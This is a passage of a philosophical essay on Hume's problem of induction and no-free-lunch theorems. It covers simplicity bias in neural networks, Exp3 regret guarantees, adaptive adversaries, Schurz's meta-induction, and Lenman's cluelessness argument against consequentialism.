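
Goldblum and colleagues also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, assigned to number sequences generated from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as a sequence's shortest formula grew longer, and the largest version of GPT-3 had a stronger bias toward simple sequences than the smallest. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, so they also tested GPT-2, released in 2019, before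 any training, with its internal settings chosen at random. It still produced repetitive sequences far more often than a uniform distribution would. Training made the bias stronger.

These results are strong evidence that a uniform prior is wrong for data of this kind, but they are less informative about how to choose acts. A world in which only one of 1,000 acts works is also highly compressible, yet every rule for finding that act does equally well on average. Häggström's point about mutations is more relevant to choosing acts, because it concerns whether an act similar to one that worked is likely to work too.

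### Whether the preference is really for simplicity

Mingard and colleagues found a similar preference for simple functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). The prior probability that a network computes a given function falls roughly as 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so without this preference the complex functions would far outweigh the simple ones. They add that simplicity is probably only one of many biases in such networks. As Sterkenburg notes, they measured complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They therefore showed that the networks' bias resembles that particular algorithm's, not that the networks prefer simplicity in every sense.

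Later work has found other forms of the preference and limits to its usefulness. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes evidence that transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn simple interactions among their inputs before complex ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a learning process to choose the function each unit of a network applies to its input. For image tasks, this produced functions almost identical to the standard ones, which favor simple solutions. For several other tasks, functions that favor more complex solutions worked better.

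In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) doubt that the word "simplicity" explains why neural networks predict well. They start from a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a set of images with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to learn. When trained on the real labels, the same networks fitted those too and also predicted the labels of new images well. Many researchers conclude that, among all the functions that fit the examples, networks tend to learn a simple one.

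Older learning theory gives guarantees for methods that choose from a limited class of functions, whether or not each function in the class is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for methods that choose a simple function from an enormous class. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on how we describe it. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but we can set it to match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the name "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

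The assumption that the world is regular can be defended in at least three ways. The first is that the world itself is simple. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) reports an argument from physics that the equations behind the problems people care about are usually low-dimensional polynomials. But the world's simplicity is a poor explanation of machine learning's success if that success is the only evidence for it. The second defense is that people make data simple when they decide what to measure and how to classify it. This could apply to Goldblum and colleagues' datasets, since people tend to collect data where they expect patterns, but it applies less well to ordinary text from the internet. The third relies only on local facts, such as the statistical patterns typical of photographs.

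An agent may need only a local fact to do better than chance. A diner, for example, can do so if good restaurants tend to stay good, even if nothing else in the universe is simple.

### Two conclusions from a regular past

All the evidence so far is from the past. *what are the no free lunch theorems*, a forum post from 2025, restates the irrelevance reply for designers who start out "knowing that the environment" has a certain structure. If Hume was right, nobody can know this about the future without already trusting induction. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues use has the same problem, because it holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption.

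People may conclude from the evidence that consequentialist procedures have done better than random action because the world has been structured in ways that suit them. They may also conclude that an agent is entitled to expect these procedures to keep doing better. Suppose a machine's payoffs have stayed the same for a year, and Dora has earned far more than a random player. Overnight, the owner replaces it with an identical-looking machine whose payoffs reverse after every round. The first machine's stable payoffs still explain why Dora did well last year, but she will now do worse than chance. Even if the owner had kept the first machine, its record alone would not have entitled her to expect another good year.

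The charge of circularity is aimed at the second conclusion, and there are three main answers to it.

### Justification without an argument

Some philosophers deny that Dora needs an argument. Internalists about justification hold that whatever justifies a person's belief must be part of her mental life, while externalists hold that facts outside her mind can matter too. Reliabilists, who are externalists, think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is in fact reliable. De Grefte therefore argues in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction* that Hume's problem arises only for internalists. Hume showed that we can't give a good argument that induction works, but it may still work.

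This applies to the diner who acts from habit and the animal that returns to where it found food, since neither could state a model. It also fits John Norton's view that each inductive inference depends on facts about its own subject. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, that is good evidence that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties. The same inference from a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C is not well supported. De Grefte argues that Norton's view is externalist too, since people can make good inferences about bismuth only if the elements really are uniform.

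But de Grefte accepts that this answer doesn't show that induction is justified, since induction is justified only if nature is uniform. Suppose one player stays with a lever that pays and another always leaves it. Reliabilists can say that the player whose rule suits the machine has justified expectations. But neither player can use this to choose a rule without knowing which one suits the machine, just as Bergström's lottery player can't follow the advice to ask for the winning number without knowing what it is.

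In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, David Papineau agrees that a philosopher who calls induction reliable should give some evidence for it. He infers that inductions generally lead to true conclusions because past ones have. This argument uses induction to support induction, but its conclusion isn't one of its premises. Papineau adds that any proof that deduction is reliable uses deduction in the same way. His argument is meant for people who already use induction and have found no reason to distrust it, and he concedes that it would not persuade anyone else.

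Papineau also admits that the record isn't perfect. Bertrand Russell's chicken, for example, expected its daily feeding to continue and was wrong. Papineau accepts Goodman's point that projecting every past pattern is unreliable.

### Using induction to examine induction

Yudkowsky accepts a similar circularity in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He says he expects the future to resemble the past because this expectation has usually worked, a simple universe would explain why it has, and natural selection would have eliminated brains with very unsuitable priors. He knows that each step relies on the habits of thought he is questioning. But he sees no alternative to using his mind to examine itself, and he doesn't expect anyone to find an argument that would persuade a listener with no starting assumptions.

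He distinguishes this from ordinary circular reasoning. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The claims support each other, but nothing explains how the writer could have learned the mass of a helium atom. The account of natural selection, by contrast, explains how brains could have come to form accurate beliefs.

Yudkowsky also imagines creatures who expect patterns to break. When someone asks why they keep using a method that has always failed, they reply that it has never worked before. Papineau discusses the same argument and says only that it would persuade people who already reason this way. But unlike induction, the creatures' method would undermine itself by succeeding, because if it worked for years, they would have to conclude that it was about to fail. They can recommend it on its record only while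 that record is bad, whereas someone whose inductions have worked can consistently keep using them. Induction can also fail its own test. If Dora keeps losing by staying with levers that have just paid, her record gives her a reason to switch.

The difference doesn't help against more careful rivals, such as the player with the reversing prior. After nine pulls, her record is exactly as good as that of a player who will keep using Laplace's rule, so natural selection could not yet have favored either of them. Yudkowsky could object that her prior is more complicated, since he prefers the simplest and most stable regularities he can find. But that preference is one of the things his circle was supposed to support. People who already expect simple patterns to last can use his method to correct their mistakes, but the method gives them no reason to start with that expectation.

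### Stating what remains unproved

Another answer is that some assumption will always lack support, and people need only state it and test what they can. A gambler might state the assumption that each lever has a fixed chance of paying. If the left lever paid on 60% of its first 500 pulls and 20% of its next 500, she should drop the assumption. She can also use the bound above to check a preference for short rules. If no short rule fits her examples, the bound is almost uninformative, and she knows that she has no guarantee. But no test on past pulls can show that the next one comes from the same source.

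Stating assumptions also helps us spot incomplete explanations. For example, the success of neural networks is not fully explained by the fact that a large enough network can represent almost any function, though people sometimes cite this as the reason. A network trained on labels chosen by coin tosses can represent just as many functions, but it will do no better than chance on new cases. A full explanation must therefore mention some feature of the problems on which networks succeed.

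Stating an assumption lets other people check what follows from it and see exactly where they disagree, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. A gambler who openly assumes that payoffs will reverse tomorrow has met the demand to state assumptions as fully as one who openly assumes they will last.

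## Guarantees that need no prior

Computer scientists have found procedures that do well enough whether a gambler's payoffs last or reverse. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the best fixed act's total payoff and the procedure's own, instead of by expected payoff. If the left lever was the best fixed choice and would have paid 6,000 over a whole game, a player who earned 5,800 has a regret of 200. Some procedures have a limit on regret that holds for every possible table of payoffs, so the gambler doesn't need to know how likely each table is.

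### How Exp3 works

The best-known procedure of this kind is Exp3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) presented in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. In their setting, a player pulls one lever each round and sees only that lever's payoff. Each lever has a list of payoffs between 0 and 1, one for every round, and the lists can be anything, even ones written by an enemy of the player. One of their examples was a sender choosing among routes through a communication network, where the performance of each route may follow no stable statistical pattern.

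For K levers and a chosen number γ between 0 and 1, Exp3 works as follows:

1. Give every lever a weight of 1.
2. Set the probability of pulling lever i to pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ/W + γ/K, where wᵢ is its weight and W is the sum of all the weights.
3. Pull a lever at random with these probabilities and observe its payoff, x.
4. Estimate that lever's payoff as x/pᵢ, and every other lever's payoff as 0.
5. Multiply the pulled lever's weight by e raised to the power γx/(Kpᵢ), and return to step 2.

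The term γ/K makes the player try every lever occasionally, so a bad start doesn't make her abandon one permanently. Dividing a lever's reward by the probability of pulling it makes up for the rounds when she didn't pull it. Suppose a lever would give a reward of 0.8 and she pulls it with probability 0.1. Her estimate is 8 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.8.

For two levers and 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.009. If the left lever pays 1 on the first pull, its weight rises from 1 to 1.009, and the chance of pulling it again rises only from 50% to 50.2%. A few thousand payoffs can change the player's behavior a great deal.

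Auer and colleagues prove that, for any lists of payoffs,

G − E ≤ (e − 1)γG + (K ln K)/γ,

where G is the best lever's total and E is Exp3's average total over its own random choices. A larger γ raises the first term because the player then pulls more levers at random. A smaller γ raises the second because the weights change more slowly.

The proof tracks W, the sum of the weights. W can grow quickly only if Exp3 is collecting payoffs, and it is always at least as large as the best lever's weight, which grows exponentially with that lever's estimated total payoff. Exp3 therefore can't earn much less than the best lever would have paid.

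With the recommended γ, regret over T rounds is at most

2.63 √(TK ln K).

With two levers and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's expected total is at most about 309 below the better lever's total. Random action's expected total is the average of the two levers' totals, which can't exceed the better lever's, so Exp3 also falls at most about 309 below random action. If one lever averages 0.6 and the other 0.4, the better lever's total is 6,000. Exp3's expected total is then at least about 5,691, compared with 5,000 for random action, whatever order the payoffs come in.

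*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) proves a tighter limit for a version of Exp3, about 167 in this case. It also proves that for any procedure, some way of generating the payoffs leads to an expected regret of at least √(TK)/20, or about 7 here. Some regret is unavoidable because 10,000 rounds aren't enough to distinguish reliably between a lever that pays half the time and one that pays 51.4% of the time.

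These limits apply to regret averaged over the procedure's own random choices, so regret in a single game can be higher. For a modified version, Exp3.P, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a limit that holds with any chosen probability. In the same game, its regret is at most about 1,400 with 95% probability.

The guarantee depends on those random choices. An enemy who knows a deterministic rule can work out every pull in advance and write a table in which the chosen lever always pays 0 and the other pays 1. The rule then earns nothing in 10,000 rounds, while random action earns 5,000 on average. Dora's rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss is open to this attack. In the setting of *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), the enemy may also know Exp3, but has to fix each round's payoffs before learning which lever Exp3 will pull.

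### Why the guarantee is consistent with the tie

If every table of 0s and 1s has equal weight, Exp3 averages exactly 5,000, the same as random action. But it earns far more than random action in some tables, and it never falls short of random action by more than 309.

The guarantee ensures a gain over random action only when the two levers' totals differ by more than about 620. Under the uniform prior, fewer than one table in 10¹⁷ has totals that differ by that much. In the most favorable table, where one lever always pays and the other never does, Exp3 earns at least 9,691, which is 4,691 more than random action. Exp3 never earns more than 309 less than random action, so cancelling that gain requires losses in at least 16 other tables, and there are more than enough tables for this.

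Wolpert calls this kind of contrast a "head-to-head minimax" distinction, and he and Macready had given an earlier example of one. He argues that it is no reason to prefer one procedure to the other under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory. That is correct for someone who gives every table equal weight and cares only about expected payoff.

Someone with no prior can't calculate an expected payoff, so she needs another way to choose. She might minimize the largest regret she could have. With two levers and 10,000 rounds, the largest regret is 5,000 for random action and 309 for Exp3, so she would choose Exp3. If she instead compared the lowest totals she could earn, she would have no reason to prefer Exp3, because every procedure earns 0 in the table where nothing pays. Minimizing the largest regret is sensible for someone with no prior, but she needs an argument for it, just as she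 would for giving every world equal weight.

The guarantee is also of little use in short games. Over ten rounds with two levers, even the tighter limit on regret is 5.3, while the regret of random action can't exceed 5. The guarantee doesn't help a player who has won nine times on the left lever and wants to know about the tenth pull.

### What the best fixed act leaves out

A procedure can have low regret and still miss an obvious pattern. Suppose the left lever pays on odd rounds and the right lever on even rounds. A player who alternates correctly will win 10,000. Always pulling the same lever wins only 5,000, so the guarantee is only 4,691, which is less than random action earns on average.

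Auer and colleagues extend the guarantee to comparisons with other strategies, such as alternating. If the player names N strategies in advance, her regret against the best of them is at most a constant times

√(KT ln N).

The square root grows so slowly with N that it is only about four and a half times as large for a million strategies as for two. But there are 2^10,000 ways to choose between two levers 10,000 times. If she named them all, the square root alone would be about 11,800, more than anyone could win. She therefore has to leave most of them out, and no theorem about regret determines which to keep.

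What counts as a fixed act depends on how the player classifies her acts, which is Goodman's problem again. Let "lever A" mean the left lever on odd rounds and the right lever on even rounds, and let "lever B" mean the reverse. Exp3's regret against the better of A and B is still at most 309 in every table. But if the left lever averages 0.6 and the right lever 0.4, on odd and even rounds alike, A and B both average 0.5. Exp3 then guarantees her only 4,691 with the new labels, instead of 5,691 with the ordinary ones. Both guarantees hold in every world, so a player who prefers the ordinary labels must expect the ordinary levers to differ more than A and B do.

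### Schurz's answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends an answer to Hume based on guarantees of this kind in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023). Meta-induction applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. A meta-inductivist records how well each method she can observe has done. The methods might include Laplace's rule, a rule that predicts patterns will break, and a person who claims to see the future. She predicts a weighted average of the methods' forecasts, and each method's weight grows exponentially with its success.

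The meta-inductivist, unlike a gambler, finds out how every method did on every round. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, her success rate is at most about 2.7 percentage points below that of the best method, whatever events occur. This limit shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. If the clairvoyant can see the future, the meta-inductivist will come to rely on the clairvoyant's predictions.

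A simpler rule is to copy whichever method has done best so far. Wolpert describes such a rule as better than sticking with one method, whatever the payoffs, but Schurz points out that it isn't always optimal. Suppose one method always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and each event turns out to be the opposite of what the copier predicted. The copier is wrong every time, although at least one of the two methods is right at least half the time.

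The answer to Hume has two steps. First, the theorem gives a person a reason to use meta-induction before she has any experience. Second, inductive methods have so far predicted better than their rivals, so a meta-inductivist should favor them. The second step relies on past success, but defenders of the argument say this isn't circular because the theorem has already justified relying on past success.

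Wolpert objects that meta-induction has only a head-to-head advantage and that its average performance over all worlds is no better than any other method's. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom change them, so the guarantees provide little support for what scientists do.

He also returns to his comparison between picking the method with the best record and picking the one with the worst. Under some priors, picking the worst does better than chance and picking the best does worse. Schurz accepts this but replies that his optimality claim has always covered only methods the meta-inductivist can observe. If she can see the forecasts of the procedure that picks the worst record, she can add it to her list, and wherever it is the best method, her success rate will approach that procedure's.

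Another part of the dispute rests on a misunderstanding. Wolpert criticizes Schurz for advocating a prior that gives equal weight to every frequency, the prior behind Laplace's rule, and says that thousands of physics experiments contradict it. Physicists often model a magnet as many tiny spins, each pointing up or down, and give every arrangement of the spins equal weight. Nearly all the arrangements have about half their spins pointing up, so the frequencies are far from equally likely. Schurz replies that he never advocated this prior and that meta-induction doesn't depend on any. He also distinguishes between a person's degrees of belief before she has evidence and the actual frequencies in a physical system. He is right that the theorem needs no prior, and an experiment on magnets can't show what someone should have believed before any experiments.

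Schurz explains how meta-induction can do better than some rivals despite the tie. In an endless game, the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of worlds in which meta-induction beats those rivals, although there are uncountably many such worlds. He thinks we should not exclude them from the start. In finite games, he accepts a small regret in exchange for high success in regular worlds and protection against heavy losses in irregular ones.

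The second step is weaker. Suppose a meta-inductivist's list contains both Laplace's rule and a rule that reverses Laplace's forecast on the tenth pull. After nine payoffs the two rules have identical records, so she has no more reason to expect a payoff than a failure. If she sees the tenth result, she will learn which rule to drop, but someone can then propose a rule that reverses the forecast on the eleventh pull. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of strategies. Guarantees for such a pool exist if it grows slowly enough. They still limit only the total regret, not when it occurs, so they give no reason to expect the next forecast to be good.

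### Worlds that react

The Exp3 guarantee assumes that the player's acts don't affect later payoffs. A casino owner who watches her play can break this assumption by changing the payoffs in response. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) show in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that low regret may then mean very little.

Ordinary regret compares the player's total with what another lever would have paid on the same rounds, holding her earlier pulls fixed. Suppose that whenever she pulls the left lever, the owner makes both levers pay nothing on the next round. If she keeps pulling left, she earns almost nothing, but the right lever would also have paid almost nothing on those rounds, so her regret stays close to zero. Arora and colleagues remark that an algorithm that achieves low regret this way is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". According to *Policy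 Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the player's total with what she would have earned by choosing the same act in every round, taking into account how that act would have changed the world. They prove that no procedure can keep policy regret low in every world. Let p be the probability that the player starts with the act she is most likely to choose first. In the world they construct, she loses nothing in the first round. If she started with that act, she loses one point in every later round. Otherwise, she loses nothing in any round.

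Her expected loss over T rounds is about pT. With two acts, p is at least 1/2, so over 10,000 rounds she can expect to lose about 5,000 points or more. If she had chosen the other act throughout, she would have lost nothing. Her ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round both acts lose her the same number of points. No learning method could have helped her, because her first choice determined her later losses and she made it before she had any evidence. Exp3 begins by choosing each act with equal probability, so in this world it does exactly as well as random action.

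Exp3 can also do badly in a world where no mistake is irreversible. Suppose the owner runs a copy of Exp3 on the player's results and sets her loss for each lever equal to the probability that the copy would pull it. If she also uses Exp3, her probabilities converge on one half for each lever, and she loses about half a point per round. If she had always pulled the left lever, the copy would have learned to avoid it, and her average loss per round would have shrunk towards zero.

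A guarantee is still possible if payoffs depend only on the current act and the last m acts. The player can then repeat each act for a fixed batch of rounds and treat the average result as a single observation. Her previous act distorts at most the first m rounds of each batch. With two acts, 10,000 rounds, m = 1 and batches of ten, Arora and colleagues' theorem limits policy regret to about 2,000. They also cite a proof by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter that an agent can eventually learn to do well in worlds where it can recover quickly from mistakes.

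An agent who relies on a regret guarantee must therefore assume that she can recover from her mistakes, as a farmer usually can after trying a new crop for one season. This is an assumption about how earlier acts affect the outcomes of later ones.

### Dominance

Dominance is the other well-known way to compare policies without a prior over worlds. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in some, and we can then reject the dominated policy.

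This test rejects no policy when applied over all computable worlds, because every policy is Pareto optimal there. Leike and Hutter prove this in their Theorem 18. The proof, described at the start, uses "buddy environments", which are worlds that reward a policy for the first act on which it differs from a rival.

The program for a buddy world needs to contain only one finite history and one act, so it exists even if no computer can run the policy it favors. The program also needs only a finite number of internal states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of worlds. The same method works for random action. At the first point where another policy's probabilities differ from those of random action, random action is more likely to choose some act, and the buddy world rewards that act.

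This doesn't conflict with Schurz's theorems that meta-induction dominates many other methods. Those theorems are about long-run success rates in predicting events that the predictions don't affect, whereas in a buddy world one act can determine every later payoff.

### The nothing-to-lose argument

In the 1930s and 1940s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to defend induction without claiming that it will work. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often a lever pays in the long run, and she always predicts the proportion of payoffs she has seen so far. If that proportion settles at some value, her forecasts will approach it. If it never settles, there is no value for any method to find. Either way, she loses nothing by using induction.

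One objection is that many other rules have the same property. A forecaster who predicts for the first million pulls that the lever will never pay, and then switches to the observed proportion, will also approach the right value eventually. Another objection is that a clairvoyant might predict individual payoffs even if their frequency never settled down. Meta-induction was partly an attempt to answer the second objection.

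A popular version of the argument concerns acts. In a world without structure, all acts have the same prospects, so an agent can ignore such worlds and act as if the world has structure. She gains by learning from results if it does and loses nothing if it doesn't.

We can test this by giving a weight to each kind of world. Let p be the weight of inductive worlds, in which a consequentialist procedure earns g more than random action. Let q be the weight of anti-inductive worlds, in which patterns tend to break and the procedure earns g less. The remaining weight, 1 − p − q, belongs to worlds without structure, in which the two tie. The procedure's expected advantage is

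p · g − q · g + (1 − p − q) · 0 = (p − q)g.

The argument is right that unstructured worlds drop out. Even if they have 97% of the weight, the procedure is worth using when p is 2% and q is 1%. With g = 1,000, its advantage is 10. (If keeping records costs more than 10, however, the agent does have something to lose.)

But the advantage is positive only if p is greater than q, and the argument doesn't show that it is. On the second round, Dora does 1/4 better than random action if payoffs last and 1/4 worse if they reverse. If she thinks the two machines are equally likely, she has no reason to stay with a lever that has paid. The argument gives her a reason to act as if there is structure, but it doesn't show which structure to expect.

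Regret guarantees can improve her position by making the stakes unequal. In 10,000 rounds, Exp3 gains at least 691 over random action on machines whose levers average 0.6 and 0.4. It loses at most 309 on any machine whose payoffs don't depend on her acts. If p is the weight of the first kind of machine and q the weight of all those on which Exp3 does worse than random action, its expected advantage is at least

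691p − 309q.

This is positive even if q is twice p. Over a million rounds, the limit on regret is about 3,090 and the gain is at least 96,900, so the result would still be positive if q were 31 times p. A person who expects a long game therefore needs a much weaker assumption than p > q, but she still needs one, because the formula guarantees no gain if p is zero.

The calculation also leaves out machines that react to her, much as casinos react to card counters by banning them. Suppose the levers average 0.6 and 0.4, but both permanently stop paying once a player has pulled the same lever on more than 600 of the last 1,000 rounds. Random action will almost certainly never trigger this rule, and it earns about 5,000. Exp3 gradually learns to favor the better lever, so it will probably trigger the rule within 2,000 rounds and finish with little more than 1,000. If she loses only on machines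 of this kind, the stakes are nearly 4,000 against 691, and p would have to be more than five times q.

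## Unforeseeable long-run consequences

A gambler sees what each pull pays, so over time she can check whether her way of choosing levers works. Someone who judges acts by their total consequences can't do the same, because consequentialists usually count every effect of an act, however distant, and nobody lives to see more than the earliest ones. Even Exp3 would be useless for choosing acts this way, because it needs the payoff of one act before it can choose the next.

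The philosopher James Lenman based an argument against consequentialism on this ignorance in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's main example, in which a bandit named Richard destroys a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who becomes an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its total consequences, sparing her may have been a catastrophe. Most people of that time who had any descendants in the 20th century were probably Hitler's ancestors too, because his family tree has around 2^100 places for Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive.

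Trivial acts can also change who is born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) describes a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both reach every place at slightly different times and delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

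### Lenman's argument

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument in numbered steps, which we can condense as follows:

1. Acts that change who will be born usually have enormous effects that nobody can predict, and so do acts that lead to them.
2. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and so are a great many trivial ones.
3. The foreseeable consequences of these acts are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences.
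4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, then, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right, and we cannot tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.
6. But Hitler clearly did act wrongly.
7. Therefore, consequentialism is false.

One could block the argument by narrowing the meaning of "consequence". In ordinary speech, the consequences of an act often exclude what other people later freely choose to do, so the Holocaust would not count as a consequence of Richard's mercy. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, this may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism, since a person's reasons for giving to famine relief don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine.

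Other replies accept that we are ignorant of long-run consequences but deny that this refutes consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that this ignorance is no worse for consequentialism than scepticism about the external world is for the belief that such a world exists. One act could be better than another even if nobody could tell which, just as physical objects could exist even if nobody could prove it. The comparison is limited because most people think they know that tables exist, but few think they know what will happen in the year 3000.

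The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that what matters doesn't depend on whether anyone can find out how to achieve it. If people had no idea which acts do good, they wouldn't know what to do, but it wouldn't follow that doing good is unimportant. He imagines a magic box that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. A person with no clue which it will do should still care a great deal about the answer.

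Dorsey and Chappell may well save consequentialism as a standard of rightness, but someone trying to decide by consequences needs more than a standard. Lenman also argued that the only reason to favor a procedure based on expected consequences would be that it actually produces the best results, and that nobody can tell whether it does.

### Acts that nobody performs

Lenman compares an act's consequences with what would have happened otherwise. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a woman helps an old lady when she could have gone to the pub. Hájek thinks it is not true that she would have arrived at the pub 17 milliseconds after 6:03:24, nor that she would have arrived 18 milliseconds after, because there are many ways of going to the pub and nothing determines which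 she would have taken. The identity of every child conceived afterwards might depend on that difference. If chance plays a part in nature, there is also no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

Even if God revealed which arrival time would lead to a generation of Einsteins, the woman couldn't use the information, since nobody can time their arrival to the millisecond. Hájek calls this problem "clumsiness" and thinks it is worse for consequentialists than cluelessness.

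His objection also applies to the payoffs that a table lists for levers nobody pulls. These payoffs cause no problem for a machine whose maker set them in advance, but nobody has specified the history that would have followed a trip to the pub. Hájek proposes that we say only that each act gives various futures various chances, and compare acts by their average payoffs, weighted by those chances. The expected payoff calculation still works if we replace a policy's payoff in each world with its average payoff there.

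### Whether distant effects fade or cancel out

Cluelessness would matter less if distant effects were small. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act may fade with time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this view because an act affects the identities of more people in each successive generation.

Greaves also rejects the idea that good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 distant effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. About half will be good and half bad, but their total will differ from zero by about 80 units on average, and this difference grows with the square root of the number of effects. She concludes that nobody can be justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act has better total consequences than another.

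Shiller defends a version of Moore's view for a world in which chance events are common. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles thoroughly, the card's original position doesn't affect the chance of drawing it. Similarly, when Richard spared Angie, he raised the chance that Hitler would be born, but because of later chance events, he may hardly have changed the chance that someone like Hitler would come to power.

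The argument depends on the premise that the futures an ordinary act leaves open resemble a random sample of all the futures that were open before. This is plausible for moving a coffee cup, but much less obvious for an act that might push history steadily in one direction, such as saving the lives of thousands of children.

### A visible lead of one unit

Suppose that one of two acts is visibly better by 1 unit. Each act also has unforeseen effects, whose total value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. These totals are independent of each other and of the visible effects. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(100² + 100²), or about 141, and the chance that the visibly better act is better overall is

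Φ(1/141.4) ≈ 0.503,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z.

A person who chooses the visibly better act is therefore right 50.3% of the time. Her expected total is 1 unit higher than it would be with the other act, so she gains 0.5 units on average over someone who tosses a coin. So she does barely better than chance in one of the four senses of "outperform" from the beginning (how often she is right) and clearly better in another (average payoff over worlds).

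Greater uncertainty doesn't reduce the average gain. With a standard deviation of 10,000, she is right only 50.003% of the time but still gains 0.5 units on average. In reply to Lenman, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes make the similar point that a human life doesn't become less valuable when other lives are also at stake.

The gain also accumulates over many choices. If a person faces 20,000 choices like this one, and their unforeseen effects are independent, always choosing the visibly better act has about an 84% chance of producing a higher total than always choosing the other.

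In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman doubts that consequentialism becomes usable when it appeals to expected rather than actual consequences. Greaves reads him as assuming that an agent must first estimate the expected value of each act, which would mean estimating the value of the whole future. She replies that the agent needs only the difference in expected value between the acts. In the example, the agent doesn't need to know how good the future will be, as long as the unforeseen effects have the same mean for both acts.

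Everything therefore depends on that equal mean. Let b be the average unforeseen effect that comes with each unit of visible benefit. The visibly better act then has an expected lead of

1 + b,

and choosing it gains (1 + b)/2 over tossing a coin. The example assumed that b is 0. If b is −2, the visibly better act is worse by 1 unit on average, choosing it loses 0.5 units compared with a coin, and the agent should do the opposite of what the visible effects suggest.

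As in the earlier problem, the agent doesn't know the sign of a correlation, but here she can't learn it from later rounds. Even if she could observe total consequences, she would need to compare about 80,000 pairs of acts before an average difference of 1 unit was two standard errors from zero.

Hájek is more optimistic. He compares acting to dropping balls onto a vertical board studded with pegs. Nobody can predict where a particular ball will land, but if the release point moves left, the whole pile at the bottom moves left too. Similarly, he thinks we can be almost certain that giving to Oxfam has better expected consequences than going on a killing spree. Few people would disagree about that case. But the pile moves left only because the pegs deflect balls in the same way, on average, wherever they start. If moving the release point left made the pegs push balls right by more than that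 distance, the pile would move right. A value of b below −1 describes such a board.

### Indifference between acts

Greaves thinks that an agent can often set b to zero without any evidence about the distant future. For every story in which helping the old lady leads, through a long series of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help her does. If the agent is equally confident in both stories, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and only the foreseeable effects remain.

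Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which can give conflicting answers, as it did when applied to the sequences and to the totals of a lever's payoffs. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails but argues that some restricted form must be right. People who know nothing about a coin should surely be 50% confident of heads, and she says that the usual analysis of medical trials starts from a "flat" prior.

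In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason concedes more to Lenman. She says that nobody can defend the principle of indifference independently, but that without it everyone, not only consequentialists, would have to give up practical rationality altogether. Hájek remains sceptical of Greaves's appeal to the principle even in cases like the old lady's.

The conflict between ways of dividing up the possibilities does not carry over directly to choices between acts. To choose between two acts, the agent needs to know only how much the probability of a dictator differs between them, not the probability itself. If she treats the two acts alike, that difference is zero however she divides up the possible futures.

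But she can't treat the acts as completely interchangeable, because one of them visibly helps someone. To set b to zero, she must assume that this benefit is no evidence about what happens later. Having no view doesn't justify that assumption.

People expect helping an old lady across the road to leave her better off only because similar help has worked before, so the visible advantage of 1 unit also needs justification.

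### Reasons on both sides

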